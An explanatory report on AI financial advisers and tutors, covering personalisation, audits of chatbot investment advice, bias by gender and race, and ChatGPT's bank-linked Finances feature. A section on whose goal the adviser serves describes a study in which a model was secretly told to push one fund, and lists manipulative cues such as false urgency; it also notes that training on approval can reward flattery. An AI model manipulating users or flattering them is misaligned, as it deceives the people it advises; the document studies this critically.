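# Personalised AI advisers and tutors: what happens when tailored advice reaches millions of people without human review

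## How AI advice is fitted to one person, and why scale matters

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends what a particular person should do, buy, believe or study. Some are products for one purpose, such as a shopping assistant or a classroom tutor. Others are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer on any subject and were not built or licensed to advise in one field. *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), a May announcement from the chatbot's maker, OpenAI, reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans.

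Chatbots are attractive as advisers because they cost little or nothing and are available at any hour. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, expect low cost, availability and range of languages to make chatbots an increasingly important source of advice for people who face barriers to professional help. In Britain only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the country's financial regulator. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a web search, a relative or a guess. Much the same is true for a pupil whose parents cannot pay for a tutor. These systems usually lack human review, in which a qualified person checks the advice before the user receives it.

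### From a question to a tailored answer

Personalisation means changing an answer because of what the system knows or infers about the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies, normally did not encounter that user's details in training. Everyone gets the same model, but the software gives it different text to work from before it writes a reply. That text consists of the question, the company's standing instructions, and any information about the user that the software adds.

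A user called James might ask an AI adviser, "Should I invest my savings?" James is one of the fictional client profiles that finance professionals wrote for Kempermann's study. He is 42, raises two children alone, and earns about $18,000 a year from delivery driving and odd jobs. He owes $3,500 on a high-interest credit card and had no savings until he received a small inheritance.

If James types only the question, the model receives nothing about him. In the study, the question was whether to invest a small inheritance or save it. The model's general plan was to put the full amount in a high-yield savings account for now, then build an emergency fund and pay off expensive debt, then invest whatever remained for the long term. Kempermann and colleagues object that a savings account pays about 4% while James's card charges over 20%. On $3,500, that is at least $700 a year in interest charged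 against $140 earned. The objection is slightly harsh, since the plan did include clearing the card, but only in the second step, and a stressed reader could easily stop after the first.

**Facts the user types in** are the simplest remedy. If James had mentioned the card, the model could have put it at the top. To test how much this helps, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected answers from three leading models of 2025. Another AI model then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with the full profile in view. With no facts in the question, GPT-5's financial answers averaged 5.0 for the generic user and 3.2 for highly vulnerable profiles like James's. Adding five facts shrank the gap between the two scores from 1.9 points to under 0.8. The researchers call the effect of disclosure minimal. That seems too pessimistic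 for finance, where the gap shrank by about half or more for all three models, though it shrank less in health.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because no human experts checked the AI judge's scores. The judge's instructions also allowed it to take a point off for highly vulnerable users, so the scoring itself may have produced part of the gap.

**A stored profile** saves the user from repeating those facts. In ChatGPT's custom instructions, the user writes down once what the chatbot should know and how it should respond. Companies can also build a profile from a questionnaire. In the *Tailored to you* experiment, a model turned survey answers into a short description (a score of 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task"), and the researchers inserted it into the instructions for every conversation. James's profile would include his debt even if he forgot to mention it when asking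 about savings, but it would also include last year's income if he never updated the form.

**Memory** is a stored summary of earlier conversations that the software gives to the model in later ones. ChatGPT's first version, in April 2024, was a list of notes, mostly added after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats to select what to keep, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version in June 2026. If James complained about his card last month, the model could take that into account today even if he doesn't mention it. Memories can also become outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a user who comes home from a trip to Singapore, asks for takeaway food, and gets a list of restaurants there. Similarly, a model giving savings advice might tell a user to keep cash ready for a house purchase that the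 user abandoned in the spring.

When a user's history is long, the system must also choose what to include. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalisation methods, compares pasting in the whole history, pasting in a summary, and searching the history for relevant snippets. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) identifies search quality as the limit on this last method. The search can match shared words or similar meaning. A word search on "invest my savings" could easily miss James's message about a maxed-out Visa. He would have trouble noticing the omission because, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources shown under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it.

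**Linked accounts** supply facts that few people would type. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, so James's card balance would reach the model directly. OpenAI published two answers to a request for help saving a little more. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT listed general tips, such as cutting takeaways and cancelling subscriptions. With them, it drew up a budget based on the user's spending from February 1 to May 9, with a $450 monthly cap on dining and a promised total saving of about $705 a month.

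Better information about the user made the second answer more specific and in most ways far better, but its arithmetic is wrong. The user had spent about $1,620 on dining over those 98 days, or roughly $500 a month, so a $450 cap would save about $50 a month, not the $200 in the plan. The same calculation for every category gives total savings of perhaps $240 to $350 a month, half the promised figure or less.

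**Training on users' ratings** changes the model itself. People compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) notes that the standard methods mainly capture the preferences of a population. James would therefore get the style of investment answer that raters in general liked. Training on approval can also reward flattery. Researchers have built versions that learn one person's preferences, but these need a lot of data from that person, cost more to run than the text-based methods, and can fit too closely to past habits.

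### Whose goal the adviser serves

All of this concerns the information an adviser has, which is separate from the goal its developer trained or instructed it to pursue. A system with James's complete bank records could use them to get him out of debt or to find the loan he is most likely to accept, and the conversation might feel just as attentive in either case.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) built an adviser with a hidden aim. They told participants that they were trying out an AI investment platform and asked them to divide about $1,000 in hypothetical money between a stable fund and a risky one. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to push one of the funds. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also distinguishes a stated intent, such as helping or informing, from a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade or keeping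 the customer.

Financial regulation has separate terms for an adviser's knowledge of the client and loyalty to the client. Suitability is the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's whole situation. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *COBS 9A.2 Assessing suitability* requires a firm that gives investment advice to find out the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, also lists age, tax status, time horizon and the need for ready cash. A stock fund would probably be unsuitable for a client who cannot afford a loss.

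Fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in the client's interest with care and loyalty. Unlike a bare suitability test, the duty of loyalty forbids an adviser from recommending one suitable fund over another because it pays the adviser a higher commission.

An adviser may try to change a client's mind, and good advisers often do. For the fund experiment, Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as having an open goal and offering facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation gets around the listener's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. It would be persuasion to tell James that his card costs more than any investment is likely to earn, but manipulation to tell him falsely that people like him are already buying a fund and that the offer closes tonight. Those false claims use pressure to conform and false urgency, two of the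 eight manipulative cues the researchers list. Appeals to guilt and fear are also on the list.

The hard cases lie between these two. Suppose an adviser makes only true and relevant points in favour of one fund but conceals that it was instructed to sell that fund. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and by that wording, concealing the instruction is enough to make the advice manipulative. It also matters whether manipulation requires a bad outcome. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so a user who is tricked into a good investment is still harmed because he has lost the chance to decide for himself.

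### Acting on the answer without a check

Even an honest adviser with good information makes mistakes, and the result then depends on what the user does. Over-reliance means following or using an AI system more than its quality or the user's need to learn warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour and not a feeling. James might distrust the chatbot and still follow it because he has ten minutes before his next delivery. People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring sound recommendations, and so lose their benefits.

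People can rely too much on AI even when its answers are correct. A pupil who copies a correct solution from an AI tutor has done so if the exercise was meant to teach the method. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish such single acts from dependency, a longer pattern in which a person hands over judgement and learning and may lose the skill. They consider dependency more serious with chatbots than with calculators, because a chatbot is less reliable and can replace writing, reasoning and judgement together, while a calculator is reliable and replaces one narrow skill.

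A user who approves AI advice is not necessarily providing human review. Mills classifies financial AI by the human's role, which ranges from operating the AI as a tool, to choosing among its recommendations, to approving actions it has prepared, to monitoring it while it acts. At several of these stages, the human can be the customer. James's approval of a savings plan protects his right to decide, but it is not human review, because he went to the chatbot for knowledge he did not have.

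### What changes with 200 million users

Suppose, as a pure hypothetical, that one in a thousand of the people who bring finance questions to ChatGPT acted on an unsuitable answer in a given month:

200,000,000 × 0.001 = 200,000 people a month

The rate of one in a thousand is hypothetical. It would result if 2% of answers were unsuitable and users acted on 5% of those. At one in ten thousand, the total would still be 20,000. Many of the questions are about small things like grocery budgets, so many of the 200,000 cases would do little harm. At one in a thousand, a human adviser with 100 clients who each ask one question a month would produce one such case about every ten months.

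The pattern of the errors changes as well as their number. If 1,000 human advisers each have an independent 5% chance of mishandling clients in James's position, about 50 will get it wrong, and the number will almost always fall between 30 and 70. If all those clients instead use one model that has a 5% chance of containing the same flaw, the average harm is the same, but there is a 95% chance that nobody receives the bad advice and a 5% chance that everybody does.

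*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the concern about shared models to 2021 work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which showed that institutions using the same model lose the benefit of having many decision-makers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a worker whom every employer rejects because they all use the same algorithm. Chatbot advice is less uniform than that, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. Human advice isn't fully independent either, because advisers share textbooks, employers and sales targets. Still, people in the same position are likely to get similar answers and similar mistakes from the same model.

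Nobody can spot such a mistake from one conversation. James sees a reasonable-looking reply and can't compare it with what other delivery drivers received. A reviewer who reads the reply without his profile will probably approve it too, as the generic-user scores in Kempermann and colleagues' study suggest. Finding the pattern requires collecting many conversations and knowing enough about the people who asked. Companies hold those records, and outside researchers would need access to them. However, a company that finds the flaw can correct it for every user in one update, which nobody can do with a thousand separate advisers.

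Shared advice can cause problems even when it is right for each person. Mills warns that reliance on similar models could produce herding, where many people or firms make the same move together. If AI agents kept moving customers' money to the best savings rate, banks might change the products and prices they offer. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly warn that whole communities could settle on the same personal choices because they consulted the same source.

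Scale also multiplies the benefits of good advice. If a chatbot led 1% of the 200 million people who use it for finance to pay off a high-interest credit card before investing, 2 million people would be better off, and some of them would have had nobody else to ask.

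## Audits of investment advice from chatbots

An AI adviser can receive a client's full profile and still base its recommendation on one line of it. Researchers test for this by sending a model hundreds of profiles and comparing the portfolios it recommends. This shows whether the advice is tailored, but not whether it is good. To judge its quality, the audits of 2026 compared the advice with what people already do with their money, what economic theory recommends, and what human advisers would have said.

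### Which facts drive the portfolio

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) ran the most direct test of tailoring. They generated 1,000 fictional clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 a year and a wide range of savings, debts, family sizes, time horizons and investment experience. Each client also stated one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. They kept the main financial facts almost uncorrelated. Among real people, savings tend to rise with age, which makes it hard to tell which of the two an adviser is reacting to.

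Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4) then played an experienced financial adviser. For each client, the model divided the money among 20 products, including savings accounts, government bonds, index funds, gold, cryptocurrency and a college savings plan, and explained its choice. OpenAI has since released newer models.

The chatbot's explanations are a poor guide to which facts affected its advice, because it can mention a client's age even when age doesn't change the numbers. Ross and Lo instead fitted surrogate models, which are simple statistical models trained to predict the chatbot's output. For stocks, the surrogate received all 1,000 profiles and the percentage the chatbot had put into stocks for each, and learned which facts predicted that percentage. The researchers tried a random forest (the average of many decision trees) and a ridge regression (a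 weighted sum of the facts), and kept whichever predicted better for clients not used to train it.

Either type yields an importance score for each fact. Ross and Lo scaled the scores to add up to 1 and measured how concentrated they were:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here FC is feature concentration, s₁ is the first fact's share of the total importance, and k is the number of facts. Economists use the same formula to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Take five facts with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03:

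0.7225 + 0.0025 + 0.0016 + 0.0009 + 0.0009 = 0.7284

With five equal shares of 0.2, the sum is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, the lowest possible score for five facts. The highest is 1, when the advice depends on a single fact. Dividing 1 by the score gives a rough count of the facts the advice mainly depends on, which is 1.4 in the first case and 5 in the second.

A high concentration score means little if the surrogate predicts badly, so the researchers also report how much of the variation in the portfolios the surrogate explains. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, the concentration was 0.78 and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation. A rule based almost entirely on stated risk tolerance could therefore largely reproduce GPT-4o's allocations. Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse".

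The newer models did better. The table shows stated risk tolerance's percentage share of total importance in Ross and Lo's surrogates, with and without web search.

| Model | Stocks, no search | Stocks, with search | Bonds, no search | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 80.8 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5 | 62.5 | 38.9 | 45.5 |
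| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.4 also spread the remaining weight more widely, giving more of it to age and time horizon. Its cash recommendations sensibly depended most on how much readily available money the client had, while GPT-4o's depended mostly on risk tolerance. Income had little influence in most models.

High concentration on one fact can be appropriate. In every model, advice on tax-advantaged accounts depended most on whether the client was saving for someone's education, which carried 84% of the weight in GPT-4o. The menu included a college savings plan, so a competent adviser would also focus on this. Relying so heavily on risk tolerance is much harder to justify for stocks. Risk tolerance describes a client's willingness to take losses, while savings, time horizon and the need for cash determine the ability to absorb them, and a suitability assessment has to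 cover both. James, the delivery driver from the previous section, could call himself an aggressive investor, but his two children and expensive credit card debt would still limit the losses he could absorb.

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and judged the models generally capable of suitable advice. According to Ross and Lo, the study found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate, since in portfolio theory the share in risky assets depends on the investor's attitude to risk. However, the profiles differed in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and experience. None of these measures the ability to bear a loss, so the test could hardly have detected a model that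 ignored it. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt finance institute SAFE, supports the more critical view. It tested leading models on one portfolio problem in the languages of 21 countries and found that they gave nearly the same advice everywhere. The models failed to use the household's assets and debts even when the prompt stated them.

Ross and Lo also tested whether web search helps. They had to require the models to search, because models given the option almost never did. Search led all four models to spread the money more widely. GPT-4o went from the equivalent of about five equal holdings to nearly eight, though GPT-5.4 stayed at about six.

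But search also made different clients' portfolios more alike in the three GPT-5.4 models. The researchers scored the overlap between each pair of clients from 0 (no products in common) to 1 (identical portfolios). The average rose from 0.36 to 0.43, meaning two clients picked at random had roughly 60% of their money in the same products, up from 53%. Ross and Lo suggest that the search results pull every client towards the same current products.

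Of the four chatbots, GPT-4o produced the least similar portfolios, even though it relied most on a single fact. Different portfolios for two clients are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot tailors its advice, because the clients may only have answered the risk question differently.

### The same client on a different day

How much this matters depends on how well people answer that question. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, looked at an American survey that interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. The survey offered four answers, from taking substantial financial risks to taking none. Among 3,712 households where the same person responded both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

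Some of them probably had good reason to change their minds, since there had been a financial crisis in between. But the crisis can't explain all such changes. In a laboratory study in Basel and Berlin, held in calmer times, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then rated it again six months later. More than a third changed their rating by at least two points.

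To test how this affects advice, the researchers took 800 of the American households and wrote two profiles for each, identical except that one carried the 2007 risk answer and the other the 2009 answer. In October 2026, they asked seven models what percentage of the client's financial assets should be in stocks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mistral Large 4 and Grok 4.7. Some already have successors.

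The recommendation moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, counting households that gave the same answer twice. Where the answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Sending the same prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the swing. For one sample client in the paper, a 46-year-old with $37,000 in savings and investments, a 30-point swing would move about $11,000 into or out of the stock market because of one answer on a form.

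Human advisers also respond to declared risk tolerance, but apparently much less than chatbots do. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) had professionals and ordinary people advise fictional investors. Both groups responded to the investors' characteristics roughly as portfolio theory recommends, although their own portfolios also influenced their advice. In a 2026 follow-up that Bakshi and colleagues cite, the same team found that a language model's advice responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advice did.

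Advice should move somewhat when the answer changes, because the client's attitude may really have changed. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much with a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated from the correlation between the two interviews (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the client's other facts already predict (0.21). The result is (0.47 − 0.21) / 0.79 = 0.33, so when a client's answer moves by one level, the adviser should revise its estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a level. The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should under this rule.

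That multiple is less certain than the swings. Calculating it requires treating every change of answer as noise, and assuming that a model's response when told the answer is very reliable shows the model's standard for how attitude should affect advice. If the true reliability were 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six of the models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would react by about the right amount.

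The advice was less stable for younger households. The average swing was 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' recommendations also shifted more when they did.

Warning the models that the client's answer about risk is unreliable reduced the swing in most of them. But it also raised the recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all financial risk, which made the advice worse for those who meant that answer.

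Asking the client worked much better. The researchers scripted an exchange in which the adviser noticed that the client's answer had changed and asked about it. When the client replied that they had picked the wrong statement, the unwanted swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the change, the advice moved at least as far as it had without the question. Real clients will give less clear replies than the scripted ones, but asking is a simple fix, and a decent human adviser would do the same.

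### Following the advice for a lifetime

Both of these audits gave the model a tidy profile. Real users write prompts like "Where should I invest starting with $50", which MIT Sloan quotes as typical in its account of *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing, and kept 952 sets of prompts. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

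The researchers then simulated 1,000 working lives and retirements, starting at age 22 with no savings. Every simulated year went through the same steps:

1. The program picked a real prompt from someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the numbers in it with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, with no memory of earlier years.
3. A smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, stock funds, individual stocks and other risky assets.
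4. The program drew that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns from patterns in American data, and the person moved on to the next year.

In one example, a 26-year-old had an after-tax income of $62,223 and savings of $24,380. The borrowed prompt was a question about how to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2's advice was an emergency fund covering three to six months of expenses, automatic investing of 15% to 25% of gross pay, and a separate account for fun. The smaller model converted this advice into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for stock funds.

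People who followed such advice every year did well by the standards of economic theory. Nearly all had more than $10,000 by age 30, while over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less. Nearly all owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, whereas a third of the real respondents owned none. They also reduced the share of their savings in stocks after about age 45. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, though newer models than all three exist.

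This comparison makes the chatbot look better than it should, because the simulated people follow every recommendation for decades and real people do not. A fairer test in the same paper applies one round of advice to each respondent's actual finances. Stock ownership rises by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average share held in stocks rises by about 5 points. These gains are useful but far smaller than the lifetime ones. The study also assumes that people act on the advice, which is an open question.

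Debt is a bigger gap. It was one of the most prominent words in the prompts, but the simulated people cannot borrow, so the study cannot test whether GPT-5.2 gets people to clear expensive debts first. This matters because the largest group of Americans using AI for financial advice were "overextended", meaning over budget and carrying some debt, according to a survey by the data company JD Power reported in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026).

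The advice was weakest after a job loss. Income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even for people with plenty of savings. In the economists' benchmark, which calculates the best plan mathematically, spending barely dropped because people drew on their savings. GPT-5.2 had told its clients for years to build an emergency fund, but it largely failed to tell them to use it when they lost their jobs. Its advice to retirees also made too little use of savings. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of the retiree's assets, a well-known rule of thumb, while the benchmark almost always withdrew more.

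Better prompts fixed part of this. When the researchers supplied every relevant number, spelled out their economic assumptions and told the model to act as a professional planner, the drop in spending after a job loss was smaller and shorter. But GPT-5.2 still rarely told people to rebalance by selling some of any holding that had grown too large a share of the portfolio. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that regular people don't write their prompts the way a finance professor does.

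Ordinary users may also not know which facts to give a chatbot. Michigan Public describes a financial planner, Danielle Harrison, who asked a chatbot how to structure her firm now that her husband was joining it. The chatbot confidently recommended one type of company, then switched to another after she added more details. She kept asking because she knew enough to doubt the first answer.

### Better than nothing and still unsuitable

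These results can be reconciled because advice can easily improve on what people already do and still fall short of a suitability rule. Choukhmane and colleagues mainly compared the advice with people's existing behaviour, which is often to save little and own no stocks. Ross and Lo compared it with what a suitability rule requires.

Suppose James's inheritance is just enough to clear his credit card debt. If he leaves the money in an account that pays nothing, the card's 20% interest costs him $700 over the year. If he takes a chatbot's advice to move it to a savings account at 4%, his net cost falls to $560. If he pays off the card, he pays no interest. The chatbot's advice leaves him $140 better off than no advice, but $560 worse off than suitable advice.

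A good average can also hide people whom the advice makes worse off. Moving idle cash into a stock fund is sound advice for most people with decades until retirement, but bad advice for somebody who needs the cash for next year's rent. A model that gives little weight to savings or time horizon will sometimes recommend it to the wrong person. An adviser owes each client suitable advice, so gains for the majority do not excuse unsuitable advice to the others.

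For someone who would otherwise do nothing, I expect the general advice in these studies (build a buffer, avoid picking individual stocks, start investing early) to help more often than it hurts. The case for relying on a chatbot weakens as the decision depends more on personal details, such as a job loss or a large debt.

### Chatbots against human advisers

Chatbots can also be compared with human advisers, who have faults of their own. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Each adviser and model chose one of seven portfolios, ranging from very safe to very risky, for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients.

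Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the humans and responded less to differences between clients. Over 20 years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 with the most cautious model set-up and £230,700 under the average human recommendation. The safer portfolios gave little extra protection because they were almost as volatile over the long run.

The researchers then subtracted fees. A typical 1% annual charge reduced the human adviser's result to about £190,300, which eliminated almost all of its lead over the most cautious model. With fees above 1.03% a year, even that model came out ahead.

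Individual models varied widely around this average. Some newer ones recommended more risk than the humans did, and one GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations. Models released since GPT-5.2 could recommend more or less risk than the humans did.

The human advisers' choices are not a reliable standard of correct advice either. According to an earlier version of the study (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025, *Financial advice behavior*), the advisers worked in private banking in Western Europe and completed the survey in late 2019 and early 2020. Those who held more stocks themselves tended to put their real clients into more stocks and were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. Over a third of the advisers' real clients had more than $30 million, so the comparison has little bearing on James, whom a private bank would not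 take on.

Chatbots also disagree with one another. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes how researchers gave three scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. They used the free versions in a single week of August 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and all seven companies have updated their products since.

In one scenario, a 30-year-old earned $100,000 and had a spouse out of work, two children and no mortgage. Claude recommended an emergency fund of $37,500, about $10,000 more than the others' average. For a cautious investor with $300,000, Gemini suggested seeing a professional and gave no figures. All seven agreed on one thing, that a retired couple should withdraw 4% of their savings a year. The researchers count this as sound because it matches traditional planning advice. By the benchmark of Choukhmane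 and colleagues, it is too cautious for most people, so the models may agree only because they learned the same rule of thumb.

### Differences by gender and race

The Georgia researchers also varied the race and gender of the person in each scenario. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for white men. Meta AI recommended portfolios with fewer stocks for women. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggests that a model might recommend a larger fund for a minority man on the assumption that he would take longer to find a new job. A larger fund could make sense for someone who would take longer, but the assumption would be based on his race.

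Chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt, so a gap between the advice given to two profiles could be chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same prompt five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). Detecting a small bias amid that much variation takes many repetitions.

*The Worth of a "Wo"* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) tested 33 models from five companies with prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds. The gap appeared across companies and model generations, and it shrank but did not vanish when the prompts included more about the investor. On $50,000 of savings, the difference is $900, which is small for one person, but unlike random errors, it consistently lowers the amount women are advised to put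 into stocks.

Choukhmane and colleagues separated what people write from how the model responds. They first ran the lifetime simulation twice, once with prompts by men and once with prompts by women, keeping pay, job losses and market returns identical. The women's prompts led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks.

Next, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Changing the label on the same text isolates the model's response to gender, while comparing men's and women's prompts under the same label isolates the effect of what they wrote. In a single year's advice, the recommended share in diversified stock funds was 0.96 percentage points lower for prompts written by women, and the female label lowered it by another 0.54. About two-thirds of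 the combined 1.50-point gap therefore came from the prompts and one-third from the model. This split applies to one year's advice, not to the $60,000.

Some of the larger part may be proper tailoring to different circumstances and wishes, since women wrote more about debt and safe savings products and men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies. Some may only reflect differences in how people phrase a question. The smaller part is much harder to defend, because the client's finances and wishes were exactly the same.

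The same experiment with GPT-5.2 found that stating one's race had almost no effect on stock recommendations. They differed by 0.03 points between "I am Black" and "I am White", and by a statistically insignificant 0.16 points between "I am Asian" and "I am White". This does not contradict the Georgia results, which came from other models and mostly concerned emergency savings. Choukhmane and colleagues' estimates of how race affects savings advice are too imprecise to rule out a gap of several percentage points of income. They also note that developers may train models not to react to explicit racial labels, in which case a name or a dialect could still have an effect.

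Human advisers also treat women differently. Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in financial advice*, studied the minutes of about 27,000 advisory meetings and found that advisers recommended more expensive funds to women. Women also received rebates on the upfront fee less often than men who bought the same fund. Chatbots are easier to audit for such differences, because anyone with access can change only the client's gender in a prompt and send it again, without needing the records of thousands of private meetings.

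## ChatGPT linked to bank accounts, and United States law on advice

Choukhmane and colleagues found that most people who ask a chatbot about money leave out the amounts. On May 15, 2026, OpenAI released a feature, now called Finances, that lets ChatGPT look up the amounts by connecting to a user's bank, card and investment accounts. It can answer much as a financial adviser would, but OpenAI has no adviser's licence for it, and American law does not clearly settle whether it needs one.

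### What ChatGPT can see and do

ChatGPT connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data to apps at the customer's request and covers more than 12,000 institutions. ChatGPT sorts the user's transactions into categories and shows spending, subscriptions, upcoming bills and investments on a dashboard. It cannot see full account numbers. Users can add facts missing from their bank records, such as a loan from their parents, and ChatGPT can save these as "financial memories" for later conversations about money. Users can view or delete these memories. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in the chat history stays until the user deletes those chats.

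At launch, the feature was available only to American subscribers to the Pro plan, which cost $100 a month according to Quartz. OpenAI added the cheaper Plus plan on June 25. Its current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, also lists the Free and Go plans, still only in the United States. OpenAI has since added credit reports from the credit bureau Experian and a tool that estimates the user's taxes. Anthropic released a similar feature for Claude in November (Levytam, 2026, *Claude Adds Bank Account Connections for Personal Finance*).

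ChatGPT's Finances feature cannot move money, pay bills, trade or open accounts. ChatGPT therefore can't empty an account by mistake, but it can still give bad advice that the user acts on right away in a banking app.

The data can also be incomplete, because a bank may share a balance but not the interest rate, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT could then have the amount that James, the delivery driver, owes on his credit card but not how expensive the debt is. ChatGPT can also overstate spending by counting both card purchases and the payment that covers them.

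OpenAI tested the feature on difficult personal finance tasks, using criteria it developed with finance professionals. The default model at launch, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored 79 out of 100. That score combines quality and accuracy, so it doesn't measure how often the model gave harmful advice.

OpenAI says the feature is no replacement for professional financial advice. Its help page adds that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser or broker-dealer, and that users are responsible for their own decisions. The page also lists moving money and acting as the user's investment adviser among the things ChatGPT "cannot" do. The software has no means of moving money, but whether it acts as an adviser depends on what it tells people and how the law classifies that.

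### Agents that place the trades

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents, which can place trades as well as choose them (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can trade only with money the customer puts into a separate account, but according to The Information, it can also analyse the customer's holdings in other Robinhood accounts. Trading began with shares only, and customers can disconnect the agent at any time.

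Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Finder later reported about 200,000 customers and over $1.6 billion in trades. Those customers are less than 1% of Robinhood's 27.7 million, and their trades average about $8,000 each customer. The money at risk is probably smaller, since trading volume counts the same dollars each time the agent buys or sells.

Robinhood now requires customers to approve each trade unless they turn approvals off, according to its current product page, *Put institutional power to work*. Customers can also now choose a model and set up an agent inside Robinhood's app.

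The disclaimers have hardly changed. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders. This is fairly reasonable for a program a customer brought in from elsewhere, but harder to accept for an agent that Robinhood offers in its own app. Robinhood distinguishes "Robinhood Agents" from external ones on the product page, yet still describes the agent as third-party in the page's disclaimer.

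### Who counts as an investment adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any person or company in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Securities include shares, bonds and investment funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, enforces the Act. In 1987, SEC staff issued guidance explaining the main tests for who is covered.

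Much of what Finances does, such as drawing up a grocery budget or listing subscriptions to cancel, is not advice about securities. But OpenAI also offers to review the user's portfolio allocation, and the 1987 guidance covers even general advice on whether to hold securities or some other investment. If ChatGPT told James to put his inheritance into a stock fund, that would very likely count as advice about securities.

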